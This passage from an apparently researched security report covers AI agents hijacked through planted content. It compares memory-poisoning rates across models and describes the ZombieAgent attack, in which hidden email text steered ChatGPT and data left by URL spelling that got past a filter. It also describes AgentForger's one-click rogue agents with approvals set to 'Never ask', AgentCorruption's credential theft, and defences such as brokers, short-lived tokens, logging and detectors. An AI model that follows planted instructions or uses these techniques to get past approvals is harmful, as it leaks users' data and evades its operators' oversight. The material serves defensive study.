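| Model | Storage, assistant decides | Storage, separate program decides | Retrieval | Action after retrieval | Product |
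|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Almost all the difference between models comes from how often they store false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few, but when a false memory was in its context, it acted on it 60% of the time. The paper's headline range of 60–89% covers only this last stage, acting on a false memory already in context. The introduction mistakenly calls the range a retrieval rate, and quoting it as the chance of a successful attack overstates the risk for every model.

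Multiplying the rates gives only an estimate. The paper's own combined figures for these requests run from 3% to 66%, so 79% for GPT-5.4 is probably too high. This may be because the false memories that are easiest to plant are not the ones models act on most readily. Some commercial assistants also skip the retrieval stage. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT places every stored memory in the context.

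False memories about how the assistant talks were easier to plant. When the assistant decided what to remember, it stored them 64.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% on GPT-5.5, the lowest and highest rates, and the combined rate for related requests was 41.0–73.9%. An older attack, which hides the instruction in a fake user review, succeeded on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time, so a developer who had tested GPT-5.5 with that method alone would have thought it nearly immune.

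The software around the model also affected the results: GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. The researchers then took attacks that had worked in the main experiment and tried them by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that real products are vulnerable, but it does not give a success rate for new attacks because these had already been shown to work.

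Warnings in the system prompt helped some models more than others. On Kimi K2.6, an automatically refined warning cut storage of false memories about talk from 95.0% to 6.2%, but attack text tuned against that warning raised it back to 64.6%. The same warning kept the rate at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even against the tuned attack. The researchers also built detectors for poisoned documents, which are covered under detection.

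A false memory has little effect on requests unrelated to it. For such requests, retrieval of memories about actions fell to 13–18%, and action after retrieval fell to 6–17%. An operator who tests the agent on a few random tasks will therefore usually see nothing wrong, which helps the attacker stay hidden. When the memory does take effect, it tends to look like a user preference or a workflow rule, and the model can follow it while still completing the user's task.

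A false memory is harder to hide in a busy agent. Multiplying the two rates for unrelated requests gives roughly a 1–2% chance of a wrong action per request. If those rates held for the support agent, a false memory would cause between 17 and 44 wrong actions a day on unrelated emails alone. To keep it unnoticed for 53 hours, the attacker would have to word it narrowly, perhaps so that it applied only to wholesale accounts. An executive's AI assistant that handles 20 requests a day would go wrong on an unrelated request only once every two to six days, so a false memory could stay hidden much longer without special wording.

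### Two demonstrations of persistence

Security researchers have shown two ways to keep control of a commercial agent after the first contact. Both are demonstrations, not attacks on victims.

ZombieAgent, an attack devised by the security firm Radware, used ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email as white or zero-size text, and ChatGPT followed them when the user asked it to read the mail. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from sending data out by adding it to the end of a web address. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* explains that Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses in order, without altering any of them.

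To make the attack last, Radware had the agent save malicious rules in its long-term memory. The rules took effect each time the victim used the agent, so the attacker did not need to send a second email. The agent ran entirely in OpenAI's cloud, so the victim's firewall and the monitoring software on staff computers would record nothing, according to a Radware release reproduced in KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*. Radware is a security vendor with an interest in alarming people about such gaps, but this one follows directly from where the agent runs.

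Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware did not explain how the fix worked. Particle.news, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI restricted the agent from opening links from emails. That would stop data from leaving by that route, but it would not delete a rule already saved in the agent's memory.

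AgentForger, from Zenity Labs, needed no stored memory. It exploited OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which employees build by describing what they want in a chat. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the page for building an agent accepted a starting prompt in its web address and ran it automatically. An attacker could therefore put full instructions for building an agent in a link and email it to an employee as a productivity tip.

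One click was enough if the employee was logged in and had already connected at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack. The builder created an agent under the employee's name, attached the connected services, and changed every approval setting to "Never ask". OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that actions which change data need human approval by default, but the agent's author can relax this, and here the attacker's prompt was able to act with the author's permissions. No consent screen appeared because the employee had authorised those services earlier, as Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* notes.

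The builder then set up twelve hourly schedules, five minutes apart, so the agent ran 288 times a day. On each run, it looked in the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker with "TASK" in the subject line, carried out their instructions and emailed back the results. In the demonstration, it searched Slack, found a database username and password, and sent both to the attacker. An investigator would have found a published agent with a plausible name, using permissions the employee had granted.

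Zenity reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the prompt from the web address. This stopped new links from working, but would not by itself remove an agent that an earlier link had created. AgentForger doesn't fit Chu's classes well, because the delay between the click and the first harmful run could be only minutes, yet the attacker could stay for months.

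### Dates from real incidents

Companies sometimes publish enough about their own compromises to show when they happened. Three recent cases involve services that held tokens for many customers' accounts. Drift, a chat product from Salesloft, connected to customers' Salesforce records. Context.ai ran an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications, and an attacker used it to reach the hosting company Vercel. Composio connects AI agents to other software.

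| | Salesloft Drift (2025) | Vercel (2026) | Composio (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | March–June, through a GitHub account | By March, at Context.ai | No public date |
| First known misuse | 8 August | No public date | 21 May, 01:05 |
| Detection | No public date; by 20 August | No public date; Context.ai recognised the token theft on 19 April | 21 May, no public time |
| Revocation | Salesforce tokens 20 August; email tokens about 28 August | No public date | GitHub tokens "immediately"; remaining older keys from 23 May, 23:00 |
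| Disclosure | 20 August; wider warning 26–27 August | 19 April | 21 May |
| Injected content? | None reported; stolen tokens | None reported; stolen token | Not stated; stolen tokens |

The Salesloft case has the fullest record. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, Google, 2025) dates the misuse of Salesforce tokens from 8 August, 12 days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them. The attackers exported records in bulk and searched them for more passwords and keys. They also deleted the jobs that had run their queries, though the logs survived. Salesloft later traced the intrusion to its GitHub account. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that the attackers explored Salesloft's systems between March and June, then took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. If they got in during March, the two companies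 revoked the tokens 142 to 172 days later. The date the tokens were stolen is not public, so the detection lag could be anywhere from days to months.

Salesloft's estimate of the damage also grew. According to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025), Salesloft's notice of 20 August concerned the Salesforce connection, but a week later Salesloft confirmed that every Drift connection could be affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift's email tokens on 9 August. Google then revoked those tokens, about 19 days after the attackers had used them. Workday learned of the problem on 23 August. Elastic received no notice that the incident affected it, and discovered an exposed email account only because it investigated anyway.

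In the Vercel case, Context.ai detected the intrusion but not the theft. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company found an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and shut those systems down. It learned on 19 April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. A Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then read customers' stored settings, which can include keys and passwords. At least one token still worked after Context.ai shut down the systems it came from.

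Trend Micro (2026) first dated the initial compromise to June 2024, which implied that the attackers had gone unnoticed for about 22 months. Two days after Vercel's disclosure, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026, which implied about two months. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai has confirmed the February date. Trend Micro's first timeline also included one customer's claim that OpenAI had warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's bulletin.

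Composio responded much faster. Composio (2026) asked customers to check their GitHub activity between 01:05 and 09:15 on 21 May, and had published its bulletin by 11:45 that morning. The list of leaked connections included 5,001 GitHub accounts. On 23 May, Composio warned that its own API keys might also have leaked. It revoked 5,241 of the most exposed keys that day and began deleting all the older ones at 23:00, about 70 hours after the start of the period customers had been asked to check. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* shows that one customer was still finding unusual activity in its Composio account on 23 May.

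The Composio case is also the only one of the three in which attackers broke in through an AI agent. They gained access to an internal agentic tool that monitored Composio's systems and used it to reach the automated software that repairs connections. Composio does not say whether they steered the tool with planted text or exploited an ordinary software flaw. So none of the three cases gives a confirmed detection lag for an agent hijacked through something it read.

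### Who notices, and which cases never get a date

A company whose token is stolen often learns of it from someone else. Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* reports that Salesforce contacted Gainsight on 19 November 2025 about requests that carried Gainsight's tokens but came from unfamiliar internet addresses. Salesforce also alerted Klue, another software company, in June 2026, and Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* reports that Klue replaced its credentials the same morning. At Grafana Labs, an attacker used a leaked bot credential on 14 May 2026 and published a ransom demand late the next day. The security team learned of the attack on the morning of 16 May, 49 hours after the first malicious change and more than 11 hours after the demand.

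Salesforce noticed the Gainsight compromise because requests came from an unfamiliar address. That clue would not have helped the retailer, because a hijacked agent sends its requests from its usual address. Outsiders can therefore spot incidents with stolen tokens more easily, which may partly explain why these make up most of the publicly reported cases.

Long delays can occur without an attacker. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the access was not discovered until August. Nobody reported that outside content had hijacked the agent, so the case is a comparison for the delay rather than an example of prompt injection.

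All these dates come from compromises that someone found. Suppose attackers hijack ten support agents like the retailer's, and the operators discover four of them, after 1, 3, 10 and 60 days. The median in published reports would be six and a half days. The other six hijacks are still running, so the median for all ten is unknown and could be far longer. Undetected compromises are probably also less conspicuous. Salesloft's attackers exported records in bulk and Grafana's demanded money, but someone taking 20 records a day from a support mailbox would not need to do either.

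## Issuing credentials that limit the loss before revocation

An operator who can't count on noticing a compromise quickly can still decide in advance how much an agent's credentials will allow in the meantime. The loss depends on how fast the agent works and how long it keeps its access after it starts doing harm:

harmful calls = call rate × (active time before detection + decision lag + revocation lag)

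The active time before detection is the detection lag minus the dormant period. The result is an upper limit because it counts every call as harmful, though some may come from the hijacked agent continuing to answer customers.

Suppose an attacker hijacks the support agent, the retailer notices after 20 minutes of harmful activity, and staff take 10 minutes to order revocation. If the agent received a 60-minute access token just before the order, and no one can cancel that token early, it works for another hour. At 10 calls a minute, the attacker can make up to 10 × (20 + 10 + 60) = 900 calls. With a 5-minute token, the maximum is 10 × (20 + 10 + 5) = 350. The table also includes the slower response from the earlier timeline, in which the agent did harm for 150 minutes before anyone recognised the compromise.

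| Token lifetime | 20 min active, 10 min to decide | 150 min active, 20 min to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 900 calls | 2,300 calls |
| 5 minutes | 350 calls | 1,750 calls |
| 1 minute | 310 calls | 1,710 calls |

Shortening the token's lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 prevents 550 calls in both columns, because the lifetime affects only the revocation lag. That is 61% of the loss when the retailer responds quickly and 24% when it responds slowly. A one-minute lifetime prevents only 40 more, and the agent has to renew its token 1,440 times a day instead of 288.

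Short token lifetimes protect better against theft than against hijacking. A thief who copies only a 5-minute access token loses access within five minutes, even if nobody notices the theft. A hijacked agent, however, renews its token as usual, and the issuer has no reason to refuse. As long as the hijack goes unnoticed, the agent can make 14,400 calls a day whether its tokens last a minute or a week. A thief who also took the refresh token can keep renewing too, and isn't held to the agent's usual pace. A short lifetime reduces the loss before detection only if renewal depends on a check that the attacker doesn't control.

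### Limits by time and limits by number of calls

*The Bureaucracy of Speed*, by Vladyslav Parakhin of the identity company Okta, proposes limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, so that the loss before revocation would not depend on the agent's speed. After using up those operations, the agent would have to ask for a new credential.

Parakhin borrows the idea from processor design. Each processor core keeps its own copy of data it uses often, and when one core changes the data, the other copies are out of date until something updates or discards them. An access token is likewise a copy of a permission, and it can stay in use after the issuer has withdrawn the original. Parakhin compares four ways of dealing with out-of-date copies and works out how many unauthorised calls each allows after revocation begins. He then simulates an agent that copies sales records at 100 calls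 per tick (the simulator's unit of time).

| Method | Most calls after revocation begins | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer notifies every agent at once | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| The agent checks its permission at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| The token expires | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The token allows a fixed number of operations | That number | 50 |

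Limiting the number of operations per token limits how much an agent can do after the issuer revokes its permission. If a token allows 50 operations and the agent has used 20 at revocation, it can perform only 30 more before it needs a new token, which the issuer will refuse. A faster agent uses up those 30 sooner but can't exceed them.

The simulation mostly confirms this arithmetic. Its results follow from its settings: a 5-tick network delay, a 23-tick checking interval, a 60-tick lifetime and a budget of 50 operations. The figure of 2,400, however, matches its formula only if the network delay is one tick. The 120-fold gap between expiry and the operation budget also depends on the settings. At 100 calls per tick, a budget of 50 runs out in half a tick, so a token that expired after half a tick would have allowed the same 50 calls.

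A time limit and a call limit are interchangeable as long as the agent works at a steady speed, but not if its speed changes. The support agent makes 50 calls in five minutes. If an attacker made it run ten times as fast, a 5-minute token would allow up to 500 calls after the order to revoke, but a 50-call budget would still allow only 50.

In the other two scenarios, at least one other method allowed fewer unauthorised calls than the operation budget. The first scenario has ten agents in a bank, with three levels of delegation, and each agent acts in about half of the ticks. Immediate notice allowed 14.9 unauthorised calls on average, expiry 29.9, the operation budget 32.3 and periodic checks 35.3. Expiry did well partly because the tokens had only 20 of their 120 ticks left when revocation began. In the second, a monitor revokes access automatically after a burst of activity. Periodic checks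 allowed 10.8 calls, the budget 16.0, immediate notice 108.0 and expiry 2,950.8. None of the tokens could expire during this simulation, because they lasted 3,000 ticks and it ran for only 300.

Parakhin recommends that agents making more than about 10 calls a second should not hold time-limited credentials. His results support call budgets as a cap on the worst case for fast agents, provided that the issuer is reliable and something outside the agent keeps the count. The cap applies to each permission separately, so the support agent could make 200 calls if each of its four tools had a budget of 50.

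A count of calls also doesn't measure the harm each one does, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls the budget allows. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a stolen token that had no limits on rate or network address. Cloudflare, which investigated, saw about 400 requests to dump databases in one hour but did not confirm that any succeeded. The support agent normally makes 600 calls an hour, so a limit on total calls that allowed its normal work would have let all 400 through. A separate limit on exports would have stopped the attacker after the first few.

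Automatic renewal is a bigger problem for the proposal. Until someone orders revocation, the issuer grants another 50 operations each time the agent asks. In the example with 20 and 10 minutes, the hijacked agent uses up six budgets, or 300 calls, before the order and makes up to 50 calls after it. That is up to 350 in total, the same as with a 5-minute token. If the agent ran ten times as fast, the budget would allow 3,050 calls, only 13% fewer than the 3,500 allowed by the 5-minute token. If nobody detects the hijack, a budget that renews itself doesn't limit the total number of calls.

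Smaller budgets also require more frequent requests to the issuer. Parakhin estimates that one operation in 50 needs a request when the budget is 50, and one in ten when the budget is ten.

### Making renewal depend on an outside check

In heartbeat renewal, a separate program called the supervisor renews the agent's credential at short intervals as long as the agent passes a check. The agent can't renew the credential itself. If the supervisor stops or the check fails, the credential expires without anyone having to revoke it.

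The protection depends on what the supervisor checks. A hijacked agent would pass a test that only checks whether its process is running. For the retailer, a better test is to compare the customer database's log with the mail server's log to see whether every customer the agent looked up had written in. The supervisor should get both logs directly from those services, because an attacker may control anything the agent reports about itself.

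Suppose the supervisor checks every minute and each credential lasts two minutes. If the check catches the first unrelated lookup, the agent loses access after at most 20 harmful calls. An attack the check doesn't recognise continues as before. The drawback is that a supervisor outage of more than two minutes takes the support mailbox offline.

An operation budget can work similarly if the agent's tasks trigger its renewal. The mail server could grant the agent ten calls for each incoming email, including one customer lookup and one reply. The agent averages about seven calls per email, so ten leaves some room. A hijacked agent could not get a second lookup by requesting one.

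The attacker could still get 300 lookups by sending 300 emails, though. To prevent this, the retailer would have to restrict each lookup to the verified sender's own record and cap the number of budgets per sender per day. Staff would also have to handle legitimate emails that need more than ten calls, which would come to 60 a day if they made up 3% of the mailbox.

### A separate identity and a narrow role

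Services can apply these limits to a single agent only if they can tell it apart from other users and programs. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. An agent that works for the business, such as one that sorts support tickets, should act under that identity alone. An agent that does a task for one person should also include that person's identity in each request, so that it can do only what both are allowed to do and the logs show both identities.

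Thakker would let a ticket-sorting agent read the queue but change only routing and labels. For an agent that manages infrastructure, he separates the permission to propose a change from the permission to apply it.

Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and he expects many jobs to need fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). At its conference the following week, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, as ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports.

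More identities mean more permissions to review. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that the harder problem is managing agents as one system when they are spread across several clouds and applications. The retailer would have this problem if its mailbox, customer database and payment system came from three suppliers.

Permissions also tend to grow. Kovalsky writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that this happens because agents inherit access from the systems they connect to, developers add tools, and broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, but the Salesloft theft supports his point. The tokens for Drift, a chat product, had the same broad access that Drift used for its own work, and he reports that the attackers used them to take data from more than 700 organisations.

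AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that Zenity Labs published on 8 October 2026, shows the harm a broad default role can allow. AWS customers use AgentCore to run agents. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that when a customer attaches a role to an agent, the agent's virtual machine gets the role's temporary credentials from a metadata service, an internal address that software on the machine can query.

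SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that a single prompt could make an agent query that address and give the attacker its credentials. The attacker could then act without the agent. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that these credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys. The theft required only one publicly reachable agent, and the default role exposed all the others.

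Zenity told AWS about the two weaknesses in December 2025. By February 2026, AgentCore accepted only the newer version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a session token first and is harder to reach through an agent's web tool. The default role stayed broad for months longer. Cornelißen relays Zenity's account that AWS narrowed it between June and the end of September.

Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, had already warned AWS's customers that AgentCore's setup tool created roles covering the whole account instead of single resources. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates that report to 8 April 2026 and notes that any agent with such a role could read and alter every other agent's memory. AWS replied that customers should not use the automatic roles in production, and it does not regard AgentCorruption as a vulnerability. That leaves customers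 to narrow the roles themselves, but they have little reason to look at a role again once the agent works.

If the role had covered only the agent's own resources, the attacker would have stolen only that agent's access. If the agent didn't need a role, giving it none would have been safer still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two other flaws, published by the security firm BeyondTrust in September 2026, that let a specially written package name run commands inside an AgentCore sandbox. The attacker could steal credentials only if the customer had attached a role to that sandbox. BeyondTrust advises customers not to attach a role if the code doesn't need to use AWS.

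### Brokers and tokens tied to their holder

McKerchar recommends holding credentials in a separate process, called a credential broker. The broker checks each request from the agent, adds the key before forwarding it, and returns only the answer. Thakker says in the Help Net Security interview that a broker is the only way to keep the key out of the agent when a service accepts only static API keys.

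He also lists ways brokers fail. A broker that adds a key to any request the agent makes will also add it to an attacker's requests. Passing the caller's token to each service creates more places to steal it, and using one key for every agent makes the agents look identical in the logs. A broker on the same machine as the agent gives little protection, because an attacker who takes over the machine may reach both. Thakker advises checking each agent's identity, giving each one narrow permissions, and listing the destinations the broker may contact.

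A broker also stores many keys in one place, so a single break-in can expose many accounts, as it did at Composio. The retailer would need to protect its broker at least as carefully as the customer database.

If the agent has to hold a token, the operator can still bind it to a private key, which makes it a sender-constrained token. Two standards let the client prove in different ways that it holds the key:

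- With mutual TLS, the client proves it when it opens the encrypted connection, by presenting a certificate. The token contains a fingerprint of that certificate, and the service refuses the token on a connection that used a different one.
- With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the client signs a short statement for each request, giving the address, the type of request and the time. The service checks the signature against the key recorded in the token.

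Mutual TLS requires the operator to issue and replace a certificate for every agent, and any proxy that ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the service must pass on the certificate details. DPoP works through such proxies but adds a signature to every call. Each service that receives the token must support whichever standard is used.

In a trial reported in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The private key must therefore stay out of any file the agent can read, because otherwise a hijacked agent could upload it along with the token. Thakker adds that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is effectively a long-lived secret.

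In the loss formula, binding a token to a key reduces only the calls from other machines, and it reduces them to zero as long as the key stays safe.

### Checking again when an effect commits

An effect commits when it becomes final, such as when the mail server sends a reply or the bank accepts a refund. Services usually check permission when the agent makes the request, which may be some time earlier. With commit-time authorisation, the service checks again when the effect commits, by checking with the issuer that the agent still has permission.

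Holding outgoing mail is the only control here that can undo part of the loss from before detection. The mail server would hold every reply for 35 minutes, then check again that the agent's access hasn't been revoked before sending it. In the example with 20 and 10 minutes, the order to revoke comes before the first harmful reply leaves. By then, a hijacked agent that alternates between looking up a customer and emailing the record could have written 150 emails, and the server would send none of them. With the slower response of 170 minutes, the emails from the first 135 minutes would already have been sent.

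Holding every reply would make customers wait 35 minutes longer for an answer, which may be acceptable for a late parcel but not for a customer trying to cancel an order. The retailer could instead hold only replies that go to a new address or contain personal data. The check for revoked access also has to happen in the same step as the action, so that the action can't go through if someone revokes access between the two. The operator has to arrange this with each service. Queued work and requests passed to other agents need their own checks.

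Holding effects can't undo a read. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* points out that if an agent has read 50 records, they are still in its context after revocation. The records can still leave if the agent can send data through a service that doesn't hold its messages. The retailer therefore has to rely on narrow permissions and small budgets to limit what the agent can read from the customer database.

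### What current frameworks and standards provide

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how many of these controls an operator gets without building them. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and they call a system well governed only if the agent still can't go beyond the authority someone delegated to it. From this they derive eight requirements:

1. The operator can trace each agent's authority back to a person's approval.
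2. Delegation can only narrow that authority.
3. Tokens work only for the agent that received them.
4. Tokens are short-lived.
5. Keys change automatically.
6. Revocation reaches the points that enforce it promptly.
7. The log covers every privileged action and shows any tampering.
8. Software outside the model decides whether to allow a call.

Dantuluri and Sundi treat the eighth as essential because an attacker who controls a model that can set its own permissions can also set those permissions.

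They then looked at the default settings of four products. They ran LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They read the code of two similar frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, as well as MCP's authorization rules. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements by default and left all of them to the developer, though none of the three claims to be an authorization system.

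MCP did somewhat better because each token is valid only for one named server, which partly prevents an attacker from reusing a stolen one, and because the server checks tokens outside the model. But MCP doesn't require authority to narrow when one agent delegates to another. The paper's two tables are inconsistent on whether MCP partly covers key changes, revocation and logging, so its exact score is uncertain.

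Real servers often fall short of the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed nine standards and found that none covers all eight requirements. Some standards ensure that a token can only lose permissions as agents pass it on, and others tie a token to its holder. They found no standard way to issue, at each delegation, a short-lived token that has fewer permissions than the last, is tied to the receiving agent, and has its limits enforced outside the model.

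A broker of about 160 lines of code combines these features. It blocked the four kinds of attack its developers had defined, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with 8,100 with a shared, unrestricted token.

These results show that the parts work together, but they don't show how the broker would perform in a company. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they haven't released the broker's code. They didn't use a live model, and they got the figure of 8,100 by assuming that the unrestricted token opens everything. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is too short to include a trip across a network.

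The broker also enforces only the limits someone has written, so the retailer would have to put the permitted recipient of each reply in the token.

### Credentials for the support agent

The retailer can combine these controls by giving the agent a small set of permissions for each email. When a message arrives, the mail server starts the process that issues the tokens, and the broker holds them. The agent can then look up only the customer who wrote that email, so a planted instruction can't make it open 300 other records.

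| Credential | What it permits | Who holds it | Limit and renewal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity key | Proving to the broker which agent is calling | A separate process that signs for the agent | The operator replaces the key every day | One more identity to manage |
| Mailbox token | Reading the support queue | Broker | 2 minutes; the supervisor renews it after each check | A supervisor outage stops the mailbox |
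| Customer search token | Reading the verified sender's record, without notes | Broker | One lookup per email, with a daily cap per sender | Staff handle senders the mail system can't verify |
| Order lookup token | Reading that customer's orders | Broker | Five lookups per email | Staff handle customers with many orders |
| Reply token | Sending one reply to the address on file | Broker | The mail server holds replies that contain personal data for 35 minutes and checks again | Slower answers |
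| Refund request token | Sending an order number, an amount and a reason code | Broker | One request per order; the payment system checks again before paying | The payment system needs changes |
| Refresh token | Getting new mailbox tokens | Broker, on a separate machine | The broker uses it only after the supervisor approves | The broker becomes a valuable target |
| Database key | Reading customer records | Customer-records server | Read-only; accepted only from that server's address | The operator must replace it separately |
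| Cloud role | Nothing | No one | The operator attaches none | Logs must leave the machine by another route |

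## Detecting a hijacked agent and deciding when to cut its access

Narrow credentials limit the harm a hijacked agent can do, but the agent keeps its access until someone notices the hijack and decides to act. In the example timeline, the retailer took 55 and a half hours to notice and another 20 minutes to decide. Good logs and detectors shorten the time it takes to notice. The retailer can also act sooner by deciding in advance how strong a suspicion must be before it takes the support mailbox offline.

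### What the logs need to contain

An investigator who starts from the first harmful call, at 14:00 on Wednesday, has to find the email that caused it and then trace everything the agent did after reading that email.

| Record | What to keep | Question it answers for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | The text, its source and the time | Which email carried the instruction? |
| Memory writes | The full note, and the session that produced it | When did the false note get in? |
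| Memory reads | Every note that entered the context, including any the host added | Was the agent acting on that note on Wednesday? |
| Tool calls | All arguments, the result, and the model response that issued the call | Whose record did the agent open, and where did it send it? |
| Identity | The agent, and the person or agent it was acting for | Did the agent do this, or did a manager? |
| Token identifier | A reference number or fingerprint for the token | Which credential should the retailer revoke, and did anyone else use it? |
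| Effects | What each service actually did, such as the ID of a sent message | What does the retailer have to repair? |

The log should never contain the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use the token. Giving the agent its own identity matters because many companies can't answer the question in the fifth row. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity.

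Storing the logs is rarely a problem. At 5 kilobytes per call, the support agent's 14,400 daily calls take up 72 megabytes a day, or about 26 gigabytes a year. But the logs hold customers' personal data, so the retailer has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them after 30 days, it can't trace a compromise that began 60 days ago.

Small omissions can make a log ambiguous. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) reports on hundreds of sessions with agents that had persistent memory. The test software didn't record what the agents saved, and in 87 of the 108 sessions in one test, that information is lost. The software also numbered the tool calls without marking which ones the model had issued together. If a model requests a memory lookup and an email draft in the same response, it writes the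 draft before it sees the lookup result, but the log shows a lookup followed by a draft. This left the order uncertain in up to 140 of 324 sessions with GPT-4.1. Across those 324 sessions, the provider also reported three different backend configurations under one model name, so the log should record the configuration too.

An attacker who can edit stored conversations can mislead both the agent and the investigator. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested automatic checks for changes to stored history. For each model, the checks caught all 126 alterations and raised no false alarms. These checks wouldn't flag the false note in the retailer's case, because the agent saved that note itself through the normal route.

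### Why a tool-call log can miss the cause

Many operators log only the agent's tool calls. Leong used a diagram called a provenance graph to study when such a log shows where a harmful action came from. Each point in the graph is an event in which text enters storage, the agent or its host retrieves it, the model processes it, or the agent acts. An arrow joins two events if the second uses the output of the first. In the retailer's case, the path runs from the note saved on Monday, through its retrieval on Wednesday, to an email containing another customer's record.

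An operator can count on seeing a retrieval in the tool-call log only if every path from the stored text to the action includes a logged retrieval. That depends on how the agent's memory works. Some agents call a tool to look up stored text, which leaves an entry in the log. In other systems, the host selects relevant notes and adds them to the context before the model runs, so there is no tool call to log.

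Leong tested both designs. When agents could get the attacker's address only through a memory tool, a logged retrieval preceded the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks, across four models and 87 scenarios. Many of the runs shared a scenario, so this is weaker evidence than 289 independent tests would be. Leong had set a standard in advance of ruling out an exception rate above 10%, but no single planned experiment was large enough to meet it.

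In another test, Leong removed the memory tools and had the host insert the poisoned record. The attack still succeeded in 33 of 40 runs with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o. The log could not show a memory retrieval in these runs because the agent had no retrieval tool. The retailer can make such insertions visible by having the host log each note it inserts. Leong points out that OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does, already has separate entry types for retrieval and memory operations.

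A log that shows a retrieval before a harmful action doesn't establish that the retrieval caused it. In 12 of 40 successful attacks where the malicious instruction was already in the context, the agent also looked up harmless facts before it sent the email the attacker wanted. An investigator who saw only the names and order of the calls could wrongly conclude that those facts led to the email. To find the source, the investigator has to compare the contents of each note with the arguments of the call that sent the email.

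### Why the standalone detector failed

Since a retrieval had to come before the harmful email, Leong's simplest alarm flagged any session in which the agent retrieved something from memory and then sent an email. Among sessions with a poisoned memory, it flagged 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and only 40 of 601 failed ones. A machine-learning classifier with 19 inputs did slightly better, but the sessions contained only 22 distinct patterns, and a table of those patterns did as well as the classifier.

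The detector then raised many false alarms on ordinary work. Across 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, it flagged 24.7% of those where looking things up was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team follows the same sequence of steps as one that looks up an attacker's address and writes to it.

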